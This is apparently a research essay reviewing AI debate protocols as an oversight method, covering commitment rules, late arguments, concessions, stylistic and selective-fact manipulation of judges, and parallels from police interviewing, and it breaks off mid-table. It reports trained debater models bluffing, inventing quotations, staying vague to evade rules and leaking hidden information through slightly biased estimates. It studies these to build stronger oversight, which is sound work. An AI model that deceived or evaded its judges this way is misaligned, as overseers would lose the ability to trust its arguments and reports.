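The forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes this as withholding the most valuable critique until the end. That description doesn't quite fit the MATS critic, which often had no valuable critique to withhold and said the opposite in its last turn of what it had said in its first. Recording the critic's first verdict would let the judge see the reversal and ask what had changed. But the record would show nothing wrong if a critic said nothing definite in its first turn and produced a real or invented flaw in its last, because it wouldn't have contradicted itself.

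In theory, whoever speaks last has some advantage. Kovařík and Carey observe that a debater can make much bolder claims when they know the opponent can't respond. In their simplified game, two debaters can give different answers that are equally good strategically, and the one who argues second then gains, on average, by the whole distance between the answers. They suggest randomizing the order of speeches or having both sides speak at once. Randomizing is difficult in a proposer-critic debate because the critic can't criticize a solution that the proposer hasn't written.

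### Three ways to stop late arguments

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes borrowing from policy debate, a format used in American schools and universities. Each speaker gives a long opening speech, called a constructive, and later a shorter rebuttal. Debaters question each other after each constructive, and the side defending the proposal gets the final speech. Debaters may not introduce new arguments in rebuttals, and judges know to ignore any that appear there.

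In a reply to the post, Ethan Elasky suggests requiring debaters to object at the first opportunity. Each side would set out its case in full at the start. After that, an argument would count only if it responded directly to something new. In the letters problem, Alice's false assumption about letter 9 was in her first solution, so Bob would have to challenge it in his first critique or not at all. Elasky also suggests simultaneous speeches, which OpenAI's rules required too.

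The waterworks debate shows how these rules differ. Suppose the honest debater first quotes the midnight log entry in its second speech, and the dishonest debater replies in the last speech that the station's clock was wrong. A strict ban on new arguments in rebuttals would exclude this reply, even if the clock had been wrong. The duty to object early would allow it, because the log entry was new. If the honest debater had quoted the entry in its opening speech, the duty would exclude a complaint about the clock first made in the last speech.

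Simultaneous speeches would stop the dishonest debater from fitting its last argument to the honest debater's. But the dishonest debater could still save the clock for the final round, just as OpenAI's debaters could save an objection for the depth limit. Elasky therefore recommends combining simultaneous speeches with a requirement to object early.

That duty seems the best targeted of the three, since the judge can check when the disputed sentence first appeared without knowing whether the objection is right. But a critic could meet it by listing every conceivable objection in its first turn. A 150-word limit would discourage this, though it would also force an honest critic who found two real flaws to leave one out. And if an honest critic needs longer to find a mistake, the duty requires the judge to ignore a true objection, and Alice would be rewarded in training for a wrong answer.

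Requiring a complete case at the start also limits, in theory, which questions debate can settle. Elasky says such debates can settle only problems in the class MA, which a judge can check from a single written proof with the help of some random choices. For debates that use recursion, he suggests letting either side pay for another round, as in OpenAI's 2020 rules, so that Alice could answer a false attack.

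None of the 2026 training studies tested these remedies.

### Rules from competitive debating

The post argues more broadly that competitive debaters have spent decades refining their formats against people who try to game them. Its author, who debated competitively at school for three years, thinks AI researchers should test these formats as ready-made protocols.

Two experienced debaters who work on AI debate disagreed. David Africa, who has won and judged major tournaments, replied that the formats show more about how debate fails than how to make it work. Debaters learn to speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it. He also thinks extra roles and rules would make self-play harder to analyse and might reduce its benefits.

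Elasky, a former Lincoln-Douglas debater, argued that the most heavily optimized human debate formats have degenerated. In his account, the only rules left in policy and Lincoln-Douglas debate set the two sides, the speech times and a topic announced in advance, and debaters often don't argue about the topic. If he is right, even the ban on new arguments may be less fixed than the post suggests.

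These are personal accounts, but what Bob learned from Kenton and colleagues' judge looks much like what Africa describes. The post's author had already mentioned that speakers game time limits by reaching about 300 words a minute. The author replied that such failures could be a reason to refine the rules rather than abandon them, and suggested testing a policy-debate protocol alongside a simpler one.

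The objection is stronger against copying a whole format than against borrowing one rule. Competitive debaters argue for sides they are given, and judges decide who debated better, so nothing in the system selects for true conclusions. A duty to object early could still work when a judge is ruling on a mathematical answer, even though competitive debate as a whole drifts away from its topic. But that drift suggests that researchers should test such a rule on debaters that have trained under it for a long time, since a new rule will look better before debaters have learned to get around it.

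### Why a trained critic stops conceding

In Kenton and colleagues' study, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. This happened when his instructions told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice, and even when they called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions.

The rewards discourage debaters from conceding the answer. Suppose Alice is right. If Bob says so and she gets all eight votes, he receives nothing. If he invents an objection that wins him one of the eight votes, he receives 0.125. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob gains nothing by conceding the answer and loses whatever chance he had. He might still concede a minor point to make his main attack more believable.

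This removes a useful signal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which language models tried to persuade someone of a true or false claim. The models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, and in only 1 of 1,467 where they defended a truth. If true and false claims are equally likely beforehand, a concession makes it more than 99% likely that the claim is false. The absence of a concession is almost no evidence either way, since the models also didn't concede in 92% of the conversations where they defended a falsehood.

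Those models had instructions to persuade but no training to win. Researchers who want a vigorous debate tend to remove concessions even before training begins. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, models assigned a wrong answer often conceded despite instructions not to. The researchers treated this as a fault and revised the prompts until it happened less. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* forbids concessions, so a debater's failure to concede isn't evidence that it has a good case.

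Elasky notes that concession makes no sense in a proposer-critic game unless it is rewarded. The simplest scheme would be a fixed reward, such as 0.2 for Bob if he accepts Alice's answer. He should then concede whenever he expects to win less than 20% of the votes, which would eliminate his weakest bluffs. But his decision would depend on what he can persuade the judge of, not on what is true. He would keep a bluff that wins 30% of the votes and drop a real flaw that the judge would accept only 10% of the time.

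In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her. He improved only slowly. When they rewarded him only for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it well. So he could often recognize a wrong answer without being able to convince the judge, and rewarding him for conceding would encourage him to leave such answers unchallenged.

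The source of the 0.2 also matters. If it comes out of Alice's reward, the game stays zero-sum, but she earns less for an answer that nobody disputes than for one that survives a feeble attack. If the developer adds it, both debaters are better off when Bob concedes. Since they are also the same model in different roles, they could settle into a routine in which Bob approves everything. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win.

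Another option is to let both sides win, as Elasky and colleagues' format does when the critic agrees with a correct answer. In training without known answers, the judge would have to decide which agreements were correct. Bob would then do best by predicting the judge, so he would endorse a wrong answer that the judge was likely to believe, and his endorsement would make the judge even more likely to believe it. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, and did no better than with no critic.

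The MATS researchers instead suggest penalizing a critic heavily when the proposer shows that its objection is spurious. This would make bluffing risky without rewarding critics for agreeing. But a judge that accepts a false objection can also accept a false rebuttal, and an honest critic with a subtle point would risk the penalty too. A developer could reduce these risks by rewarding concessions and punishing false objections only on questions with known answers, mixed in with the rest. That would work only if Bob couldn't tell which questions those were.

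## Misleading a judge without contradicting oneself

Even with a penalty for false objections, a debater could mislead the judge with true statements. Commitment rules have the same gap, because they act only when a debater says something false, changes its story or refuses to answer. Even when a rule exposes a contradiction, it can achieve nothing if the judge overlooks the contradiction or gives more weight to how expert the speaker sounds.

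### Choosing among true statements

Suppose the honest debater in the waterworks case wants the judge to find the right cause and also to blame a particular engineer. The log has dozens of entries about the worn bearing, and the debater quotes only those from that engineer's shifts. Every quotation is genuine and the verdict is right, but the judge ends up believing that this engineer neglected the pump. The other debater has no reason to object, since defending the engineer wouldn't help show that a power surge stopped the pump.

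*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes this freedom mathematically. It separates a debater's task objective, winning, from its latent objective, any other effect it wants its words to have. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater can show that it is while choosing evidence that also hints that maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked the judge to decide.

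Even a correct answer to a search problem can carry a hint. Suppose a long list has 40 marked entries and the task is to return any one of them. Either 30 are in the first half and 10 in the second, or the reverse. A program that tries entries at random until it hits a marked one always gives a correct answer, but three times out of four that answer comes from the half with more marked entries. A program that is given the identity of that half as input can search there more often, which makes the hint stronger while keeping every answer correct.

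The main result concerns Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol. In it, debater A states a probability for each step of a computation, and debater B can stop the debate to dispute one. An honest A estimates each probability from repeated samples. The biased A in the CSIRO model adds a small amount, Δ, to every estimate if some hidden fact is true and subtracts it if the fact is false. The random draws that follow come out "yes" slightly too often or too rarely, and someone with the whole record could work out which.

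B can't distinguish a small enough Δ from ordinary sampling error. The proof covers any Δ below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times K, and K measures how sensitive the final answer is to errors. If K is 1, the limit is about 0.04 percentage points. Below that limit, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation outputs yes. The information the record reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the uncertainty about the hidden fact. With K at 1 and Δ at its limit, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so this leak matters for very long computations but hardly at all for a debate of a few pages.

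The theorem assumes that the true probability of each step lies between 1% and 99%, because a step with a near-certain outcome leaves little room to adjust the number. It also assumes that the hidden fact is uncertain to begin with. The theorem measures what the whole record contains, and a judge who reads only a small part of it, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend, would learn much less.

A leak also differs from a deception, because the debater in the theorem reveals something true. A footnote describes how one could instead measure how far a debater pushes the judge towards a chosen belief, but the theorems don't cover that.

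The result is still relevant to commitment rules. Each of A's numbers is a commitment that B can challenge, and the biased debater always stays close enough to the truth to survive a challenge. A rule that punishes only false or inconsistent claims has to tolerate small errors, and a debater can choose its errors freely within that tolerance. In the bridge example, even a rule that tolerated no errors wouldn't help, because every statement could be exactly true.

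The proposed remedy also lets B challenge A if A's last W reports err on average in the same direction. Over many reports, sampling errors mostly cancel out but a steady bias remains. If Δ is at least 1/(d√W), the biased A wins at most 1 debate in 150, and an honest A with a true claim still wins at least 3 in 5. But this guarantee covers the biases that the original rule lets through only if W exceeds 256, and the judge has to do more checking as W grows. A debater could also keep its average error close to zero by raising its numbers in some rounds and lowering them in others, in a pattern that a reader could decode. The paper claims only to limit the steady bias it studies.

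Selected facts can also mislead a judge about the question in dispute. The opponent then has a reason to supply what is missing, but this may not be enough. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had people judge debates about short detective stories. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief, a guest named Fiona, wears pointed heels that leave marks in carpet. Another guest, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Both facts are true. Of the 34 judges who said they relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 correctly accused Fiona. Of the 13 who said they relied mainly on opportunity, only 2 did, and many in this group had focused on the colonel's pockets.

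### The same case in a different style

Liu and colleagues tested whether how a debater argues can shift verdicts when the evidence stays the same. They used four stories with known culprits. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side set out some facts, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal, for six turns in all. A content plan fixed the facts and conclusions for each turn, and a separate style plan controlled how the debater expressed them.

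The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles: treating one early point as the standard for judging everything else (anchoring), using technical and legal jargon, relying on a logical fallacy such as a false choice between two options, or arguing at greater length. For each story, they made two versions of each style for each side and kept one unaltered debate, for a total of 68 debates.

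The content varied somewhat between versions. The longer version added a reason with its own facts, and the anchoring version moved a key point. A fallacy changes the reasoning as well as the wording.

Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened the debates. A rewritten debate entered the study only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The results therefore describe manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and typical ones may have less effect. The analysis covers 369 human judges, recruited online, who each read one debate.

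On average, people's choices shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten case (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when that speaker had the rewritten case and 49.7% when the second speaker had it; the average shift is half the difference. Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself.

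In the unaltered debates, however, 70.8% of 72 judges chose the first speaker's suspect, slightly more than when the first speaker had the supposed advantage of a rewrite. With so few judges, the difference could be due to chance, but on these figures rewriting helped only the second speaker.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the difference may come from the stories.

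A more serious limitation is that the opponent never saw the rewritten text. It rebutted the planned content of the other side's case, so it could not expose a fallacy or ask what a piece of jargon meant, as it could in a live debate. The study shows that style can sway human judges when nobody challenges it, which is a weaker finding than its title suggests.

Commitment rules would do little about most of these styles, because a debater can use jargon or argue at length without breaking a commitment. They might help with one of the study's seven fallacies, the straw man, in which a debater attacks a distorted version of its opponent's claim. A judge with a record of the original claim could compare the two.

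Judges were poor at noticing the manipulation for themselves. About 55% reported bias in the rewritten debates, compared with 49% in the unaltered ones. Only 30% of those who read a rewritten debate identified the rewritten side. Those who did chose that side less often than other judges (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. The judges answered these questions after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

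### Whether judges use an inconsistency

Liu and colleagues analysed the reasons that 242 judges gave for their verdicts. Only nine relied mainly on an inconsistency, and all nine were right. These nine had all read the same story, in which a mother says her son left his packed lunch at home, although the detectives have seen it in his locker. They were about one in seven of the 60 people who explained their verdicts on that story. Others may have used the same clue but described it as physical evidence.

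This count is weak evidence of how judges would treat a debater caught changing its story, because the researchers didn't plant contradictions in the debaters' own statements and told the debaters to keep to the facts. But it gives no reason to assume that judges will look for contradictions unprompted.

A commitment rule's effectiveness is limited by how often judges act on the contradictions it exposes. Suppose the rule exposed a contradiction in 60% of the debates that a dishonest debater would otherwise win. If judges acted on half of the contradictions, the rule would change the result in 30% of those debates.

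Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could assess the evidence, the logic and each side's replies before they decide, an idea they take partly from research on courtroom judges. A commitment store could support this assessment by showing which claims each debater had withdrawn or failed to defend. Their study did not test whether that would make judges more accurate.

### A consistent case for a false answer

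Consistency also doesn't make a case true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters on both sides had to keep to one coherent line of argument. Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides in 200 debates on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with each pair debated once in each speaking order. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

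One debate was about whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market, or had paid for exploratory research and then given up. The first answer was true. The dishonest debater claimed that no reliable supersonic airliner existed at the time, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This conclusion follows from that premise and is consistent with everything else the debater said. The honest debater replied with the history of Concorde, and a judge who didn't know that history had to decide which debater to believe.

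The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the model. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after each procedure. The model judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Procedure | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
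| 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate moved 20.7% of the human judges from a wrong answer to a right one and 4.3% the other way. Consultancy, in which one adviser tries to persuade the judge without an opponent, moved about as many judges in each direction. It made them no more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

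The evidence that debate is better than consultancy for people is weaker than it looks. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The debate group had also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

The false case convinced 42% of the people who read a debate, despite an honest opponent. Among those who started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement. Every debate required a coherent line of argument, so the experiment can't show whether that requirement helped judges or made the dishonest debater's story more coherent.

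Most of the model judges could already answer many of the questions, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. The researchers also instructed some of them to start with a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to argue from their assigned perspective and to revise it if given a good enough reason.

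Combining several judges' verdicts helped when the judges were people. Among groups of three people who had read the same debate, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Voting did not significantly help panels of identical models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss the debate and agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was correct. A panel of identical judges may therefore all miss the same contradiction.

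### When a weak judge can check the argument

Model judges did better in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's proposer-critic experiments on programming and puzzles. Their forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds mathematics to these experiments, and they conclude that debate helps once a weak judge passes a certain threshold of capability. The table shows how much more accurate the judge was after debate than after consultancy. In each pair, the first model debated and the second judged.

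| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 |
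| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.6 (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues mainly used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. A commenter objected that this measure could favour debate even if the judge was guessing, because judges accept a more even mix of solutions after debate than after consultancy. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure on which guessing scores zero, and the same five pairs still showed a significant gain.

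Judges that only summarized the critic's reasoning again failed to benefit, and they made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check it.

The threshold describes only these eight pairs, and nobody has measured where it lies. It also varies with the task, since gpt-oss-20B gained from debate in mathematics but not in programming. Even judges that benefited may have done little checking. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which explains some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping".

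Trusting the critic worked because the critic was usually right. It chose its own side, so it never had to defend a verdict it thought was wrong. A dishonest debater would exploit a judge that trusted it this much. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained did so by inventing quotations.

These results may differ from those for factual claims because of what a judge can check. A model judge can repeat a calculation or run through a test case the critic names, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether Concorde was in service. The capability gap between judge and debaters doesn't seem enough to explain the difference, because the human judges in the factual debates were probably further behind the debaters than most of the model judges were, and they still improved.

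A judge too weak to check a mathematical proof might still recognize a contradiction if commitment rules placed the two statements side by side. Someone who knows nothing about pumps can see that "the pump was running at two" conflicts with "the pump stopped at midnight". But a judge that summarizes each speech separately could easily miss the conflict.

The judge must also be open to changing its verdict late in the debate, since contradictions often emerge only under questioning. But rebuttals made no measurable difference in these debates, and further speeches in consultancy sometimes lowered the judge's score. For example, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.641 when it read only the proposer's solution to a mathematics problem, and 0.535 when the proposer also explained it.

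## Comparing the cases: how to test a commitment rule against evasion

Seeing two conflicting statements together should help even a weak judge, but hardly anyone has tested whether it does. The table compares the main commitment rules, and its last column shows whether researchers have measured each rule's effect while keeping the rest of the debate the same.

| Rule | What it binds, and when | Who detects a breach, and the penalty | Cost to an honest debater | Main way to evade it | Effect isolated? |
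|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the answer first (Irving and colleagues) | The answer, before any evidence | The game itself, which allows no change | Must answer before it may be sure | Pick a lie that the available evidence can't refute | Yes, with search programs as debaters |
| Concede or challenge (Barnes and colleagues) | A position on each objection, in the same round | The judge; one lost challenge can lose the debate | True objections that are hard to prove become risky | Change what a phrase means, or save an objection for the last round | No |
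| Cross-examining copies (Barnes and colleagues) | The meaning of a statement, once written | The opponent, who shows the judge a contradiction | Honest copies may disagree | Prepare a complete false story, or decline to be specific | No |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The prover's answer and the estimator's probabilities, when stated | Software, which deducts points | Needs an argument that tolerates small errors | Change a word's meaning between sub-claims | No |
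| Random checking (Li and colleagues) | A true or false label on every part, before one is picked | Software and a human judge; a wrong label loses | Needs an argument that tolerates errors | Hope the check misses the false parts | No, theory only |
| Commitment stores (Robinson and colleagues) | Claims, reasons and concessions, until retracted | Software keeps the record, but debaters decide whether they have lost | Software may record a claim wrongly | Refuse to concede, or reword | No |
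| Claim, ground and stance (Wang and Yang) | A ground for each claim and a stance in each reply | Nobody; no penalty | Less freedom in how to argue | Cite a ground that doesn't exist | Partly, with no dishonest debater |
| Judging the original answer (Kenton and colleagues) | The proposer's first answer | The judge, who ignores later corrections | No credit for correcting a mistake | Defend the same answer with new reasons | No |
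| Objecting early (Elasky's suggestion) | Objections, at the first opportunity | The judge, who ignores late ones | Loses true objections found late | List every possible objection at once | No, untested |

Only the image experiment compared debates with and without a commitment rule while one side was trying to deceive. Its debaters were search programs, and they had to choose a digit, so their answers couldn't be vague. Nobody has made the same comparison with language models that were trained to win under a commitment rule.

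### How much should a contradiction count?

A calculation shows why that training matters. Suppose a rule catches 40% of dishonest debaters and 10% of honest ones in a contradiction. If the rule catches a debater whom the judge initially thought equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the judge should be 80% confident that the debater is dishonest, because 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80.

Now suppose dishonest debaters learn to word their claims more loosely, and the rule catches only 12% of them, while honest debaters still contradict themselves 10% of the time. A judge who sees a contradiction can now be only about 55% confident that the debater is dishonest, since 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.10) is about 0.55. Out of 100 debaters of each kind, the rule flags 22, ten of whom are honest. A judge who still relies on the old figure will expect one flagged debater in five to be honest, when nearly half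 are.

An experiment that ended before the dishonest debaters adapted would report the 80% and miss the 55%. An experiment that counted only dishonest debaters would report that the rule catches 40% of them, but wouldn't show how much a judge should trust a contradiction. If the rule also caught 40% of honest debaters, a contradiction would be no evidence of dishonesty.

The two rates also limit how much the rule can improve verdicts. Suppose a judge rules against a debater who is the only one caught in a contradiction, and tosses a coin if the rule catches both or neither. If one side's contradictions don't affect the other's, the judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two rates. That gives 65% before the dishonest debaters adapt and 51% afterwards. Even if better records cut the honest rate to 2%, the judge would be right only 55% of the time after adaptation, because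 contradictions would be so rare.

A fall in the number of contradictions doesn't always mean that a rule has failed, however. In the image game, debaters couldn't switch digits, so nobody was caught breaking the rule, but it still helped because the honest debater knew which lie to refute. A dishonest debater that avoids contradictions by sticking to one precise story may be easier to beat, but probably not if it avoids them by being vague. A test must measure both evasion and the accuracy of the verdicts to distinguish these cases.

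### Asking for the account before showing the evidence

Research on police interviews is the closest thing to a controlled test of such a rule on people. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer gets the suspect's account and reveals the evidence only at the end. A guilty suspect who doesn't know what evidence the police have may leave out or deny something the police can prove.

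Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, tested this with 82 police trainees and 82 mock suspects. The guilty suspects had committed a staged crime similar to the one in an earlier experiment of hers, in which guilty suspects stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Innocent suspects in that earlier experiment had visited the same shop and handled the briefcase for another reason, so the witness reports and fingerprints fit both groups.

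Half the trainees had about three hours of training. They learned to let the suspect talk freely, then ask specific questions about the evidence without revealing that they had it. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, for instance, the interviewer would ask whether the suspect owned a car, what it looked like and where they had driven that day. The other trainees conducted their interviews however they liked.

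Trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth tellers were about equally consistent with either group. Only the trained group's judgments tracked these inconsistencies. So the training seems to have helped interviewers both draw out more contradictions and use them to judge who was lying.

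Hartwig also reports how the interviewers judged truth tellers, so her results can go into the same calculation. The table assumes that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand.

| Interviewers | Liars judged to be lying | Truth tellers judged to be lying | Confidence that a suspect judged to be lying is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85.7% | 15.0% | 85% |
| Untrained | 55.0% | 42.9% | 56% |

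Each group had only 41 interviews, so these figures are imprecise: the trained group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The training also combined holding back evidence with planning questions and looking for inconsistencies.

Hartwig's earlier experiment varied only whether experimenters revealed the evidence at the start or the end of an interview. Students watching the recordings correctly judged whether a suspect was lying just over 60% of the time when the evidence came late and a little over 42% when it came early. With late disclosure, they recognized about two-thirds of the lies but only 54% of the true accounts, so honest suspects benefited much less than the overall figure suggests.

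Later research supports the direction of the effect more than its size. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) combined the available experiments and found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. But it also found signs that smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies that find little or no effect go unpublished.

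What the account contradicts also matters. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* brings together 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars contradicted themselves within a single statement slightly more than truth tellers did, but the effect was fragile and came mainly from rare, outright contradictions. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would be more inconsistent than a randomly chosen truth teller only about 56% of the time. Comparing a person's separate statements revealed essentially nothing about whether they were lying. Commitment stores may therefore do little to expose deception when they only compare debaters' statements with their own earlier ones, which is mostly how they work. In the waterworks debate, the dishonest debater got into trouble because the judge could check its claim against the log.

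### Suspects who know the technique

In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), some guilty mock suspects learned about the interviewer's likely tactics beforehand. They planned differently and chose to be more forthcoming than guilty suspects who hadn't been told, but they still held back more than innocent suspects did. This is encouraging, but the suspects had one briefing and one interview, while a model in training could face the same tactics thousands of times and be rewarded whenever it evaded them.

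Clemens and Grolig (2019), in *Innocent of the crime under investigation*, looked at how strategic interviewing could harm innocent people. None of their 94 mock suspects had committed the crime being investigated, but half had been at the scene to do something else unlawful. About a quarter of that half said they had tried to deceive the interviewer. Suspects in this half also contradicted the evidence more under strategic than ordinary interviewing, which could make them look guilty of a crime they hadn't committed.

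An honest debater arguing for the correct answer might also give an evasive reply to protect a weak supporting argument. A judge who catches the evasion may then reject the correct answer along with the argument. Training a debater to win could encourage this evasion even when it is arguing for the truth.

Police interviews also differ from most AI debates in what each side knows. The interviewer has evidence that the suspect doesn't know about, whereas the two debaters have usually read the same material and may be copies of the same model. The dishonest debater can therefore prepare a story that fits all the evidence. But it may not know which part of the story its opponent will attack, and cross-examining an earlier copy of the debater keeps that hidden.

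The technique also depends on how innocent people behave. Many of Hartwig's truth tellers simply described what had happened and expected their innocence to show. Her liars found the interviews more mentally demanding than the truth tellers did, at least with trained interviewers. Neither finding necessarily holds for language models. An honest debater trained to win may be just as guarded as a dishonest one, and a capable model may need little effort to keep a false story consistent.

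Researchers could still test the idea directly by giving the judge a document that neither debater has seen. In the waterworks debate, this might be a technician's note about the pump. Before the judge revealed the note, both debaters would have to say what state the pump was in. In a comparison group, the judge would reveal the same note at the start. Comparing the groups would show whether committing to an account first helps the judge, but researchers would learn little about debates without such a document.

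### Measuring evasion

Counting contradictions won't show whether debaters have learned to avoid them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) has this problem in its experiments, where one AI agent tries to get another to approve something. It found a false claim in 77% of the conversations where the first agent was using deception. But it doesn't count unverifiable assertions as false, so the 77% understates how often the agent made things up. A commitment rule that punishes only refuted claims gives debaters a reason to make unverifiable ones instead.

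Each form of evasion needs its own measure, and each measure can mistake some honest behaviour for evasion.

| Form of evasion | What researchers could count | Honest behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Not answering | Replies to direct questions that take no position | Objecting to a badly worded question |
| Vagueness | How many versions of the facts a claim rules out | Admitting real uncertainty |
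| Changing a meaning | How often copies from before and after an objection explain a phrase differently | Clarifying a loose phrase |
| Arguing late | New claims made when the opponent can no longer reply | Noticing a flaw late |
| Unverifiable claims | Claims that the judge has no way to check | Relying on expert judgment |

Vagueness is the hardest of these to score. One method is to write several versions of the facts and ask readers which ones fit a claim. In the waterworks case, the log can vary on three yes-or-no facts: whether there was a surge at two o'clock, whether the pump was running then, and whether the bearing was worn. That gives eight versions. "The surge stopped the pump" fits only the two with a surge and a running pump, so it rules out six. "Electrical problems played a part in the failure" rules out none, since the problem might have been something other than the surge.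 If the dishonest debaters' claims ruled out six versions on average before training and two afterwards, training under the rule has made them vaguer.

Researchers should apply these measures to both debaters and compare the results. A rule might make both debaters more cautious, and this could hurt the honest one more if its case depends on a precise explanation.

An overall count can also hide a change in tactics. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game announced they would do on the next turn with what they did. The announcements were false 44% of the time when the rules didn't permit lying and 65% when they did. Most of the increase came from announcing an attack on one target and then attacking another, which doubled from 17% to 34%. Announcing an attack and then not attacking became only modestly more common. Under a commitment rule, debaters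 could also shift from one kind of evasion to another.

### How well can models label evasive answers?

Scoring thousands of debates by hand would be slow, so researchers will want to use models. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, tested how well models score real courtroom questioning. They collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American criminal trials: the West Memphis Three murder trials of 1994, the O.J. Simpson trial of 1995 and the 2006 trial of two Enron executives. Three annotators, a journalist and two linguistics students, labelled a sample of about 800 turns.

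The annotators sorted each answer into one of four classes by what it committed the witness to. A beneficial commitment helps the witness's side, and a detrimental one hurts it. A neutral one does neither, as when a witness confirms their name. The fourth class, "none", is for replies that make no meaningful commitment on the question asked.

One witness in the West Memphis case was an expert who said that the police had coerced a confession. His testimony that the police questions had specified what the answers should be counted as "beneficial". His concession that there was perhaps no record of officers giving the defendant a key detail counted as "detrimental", though "perhaps" softened it. When asked which coercive tactics the police had used, he said that he first had to break the interrogation down into parts, and this answer counted as "none".

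The annotators also marked whether each answer was irrelevant, unclear or apparently untruthful, and whether it contradicted something the witness had said earlier. Zheng and colleagues turned these labels into a benefit score and a penalty score for every answer. A witness gains one point for a beneficial commitment and half a point for a neutral one, and loses one point for a detrimental commitment and half a point for failing to commit. If an answer contradicts an earlier one, the witness also receives a penalty equal to all the benefit built up so far, so a late contradiction heavily penalizes a witness who had been doing well. The researchers acknowledge that the point values are somewhat arbitrary.

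They then gave the same task to twelve language models or model versions, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the two scores, the table gives a correlation instead, which has the same end points.

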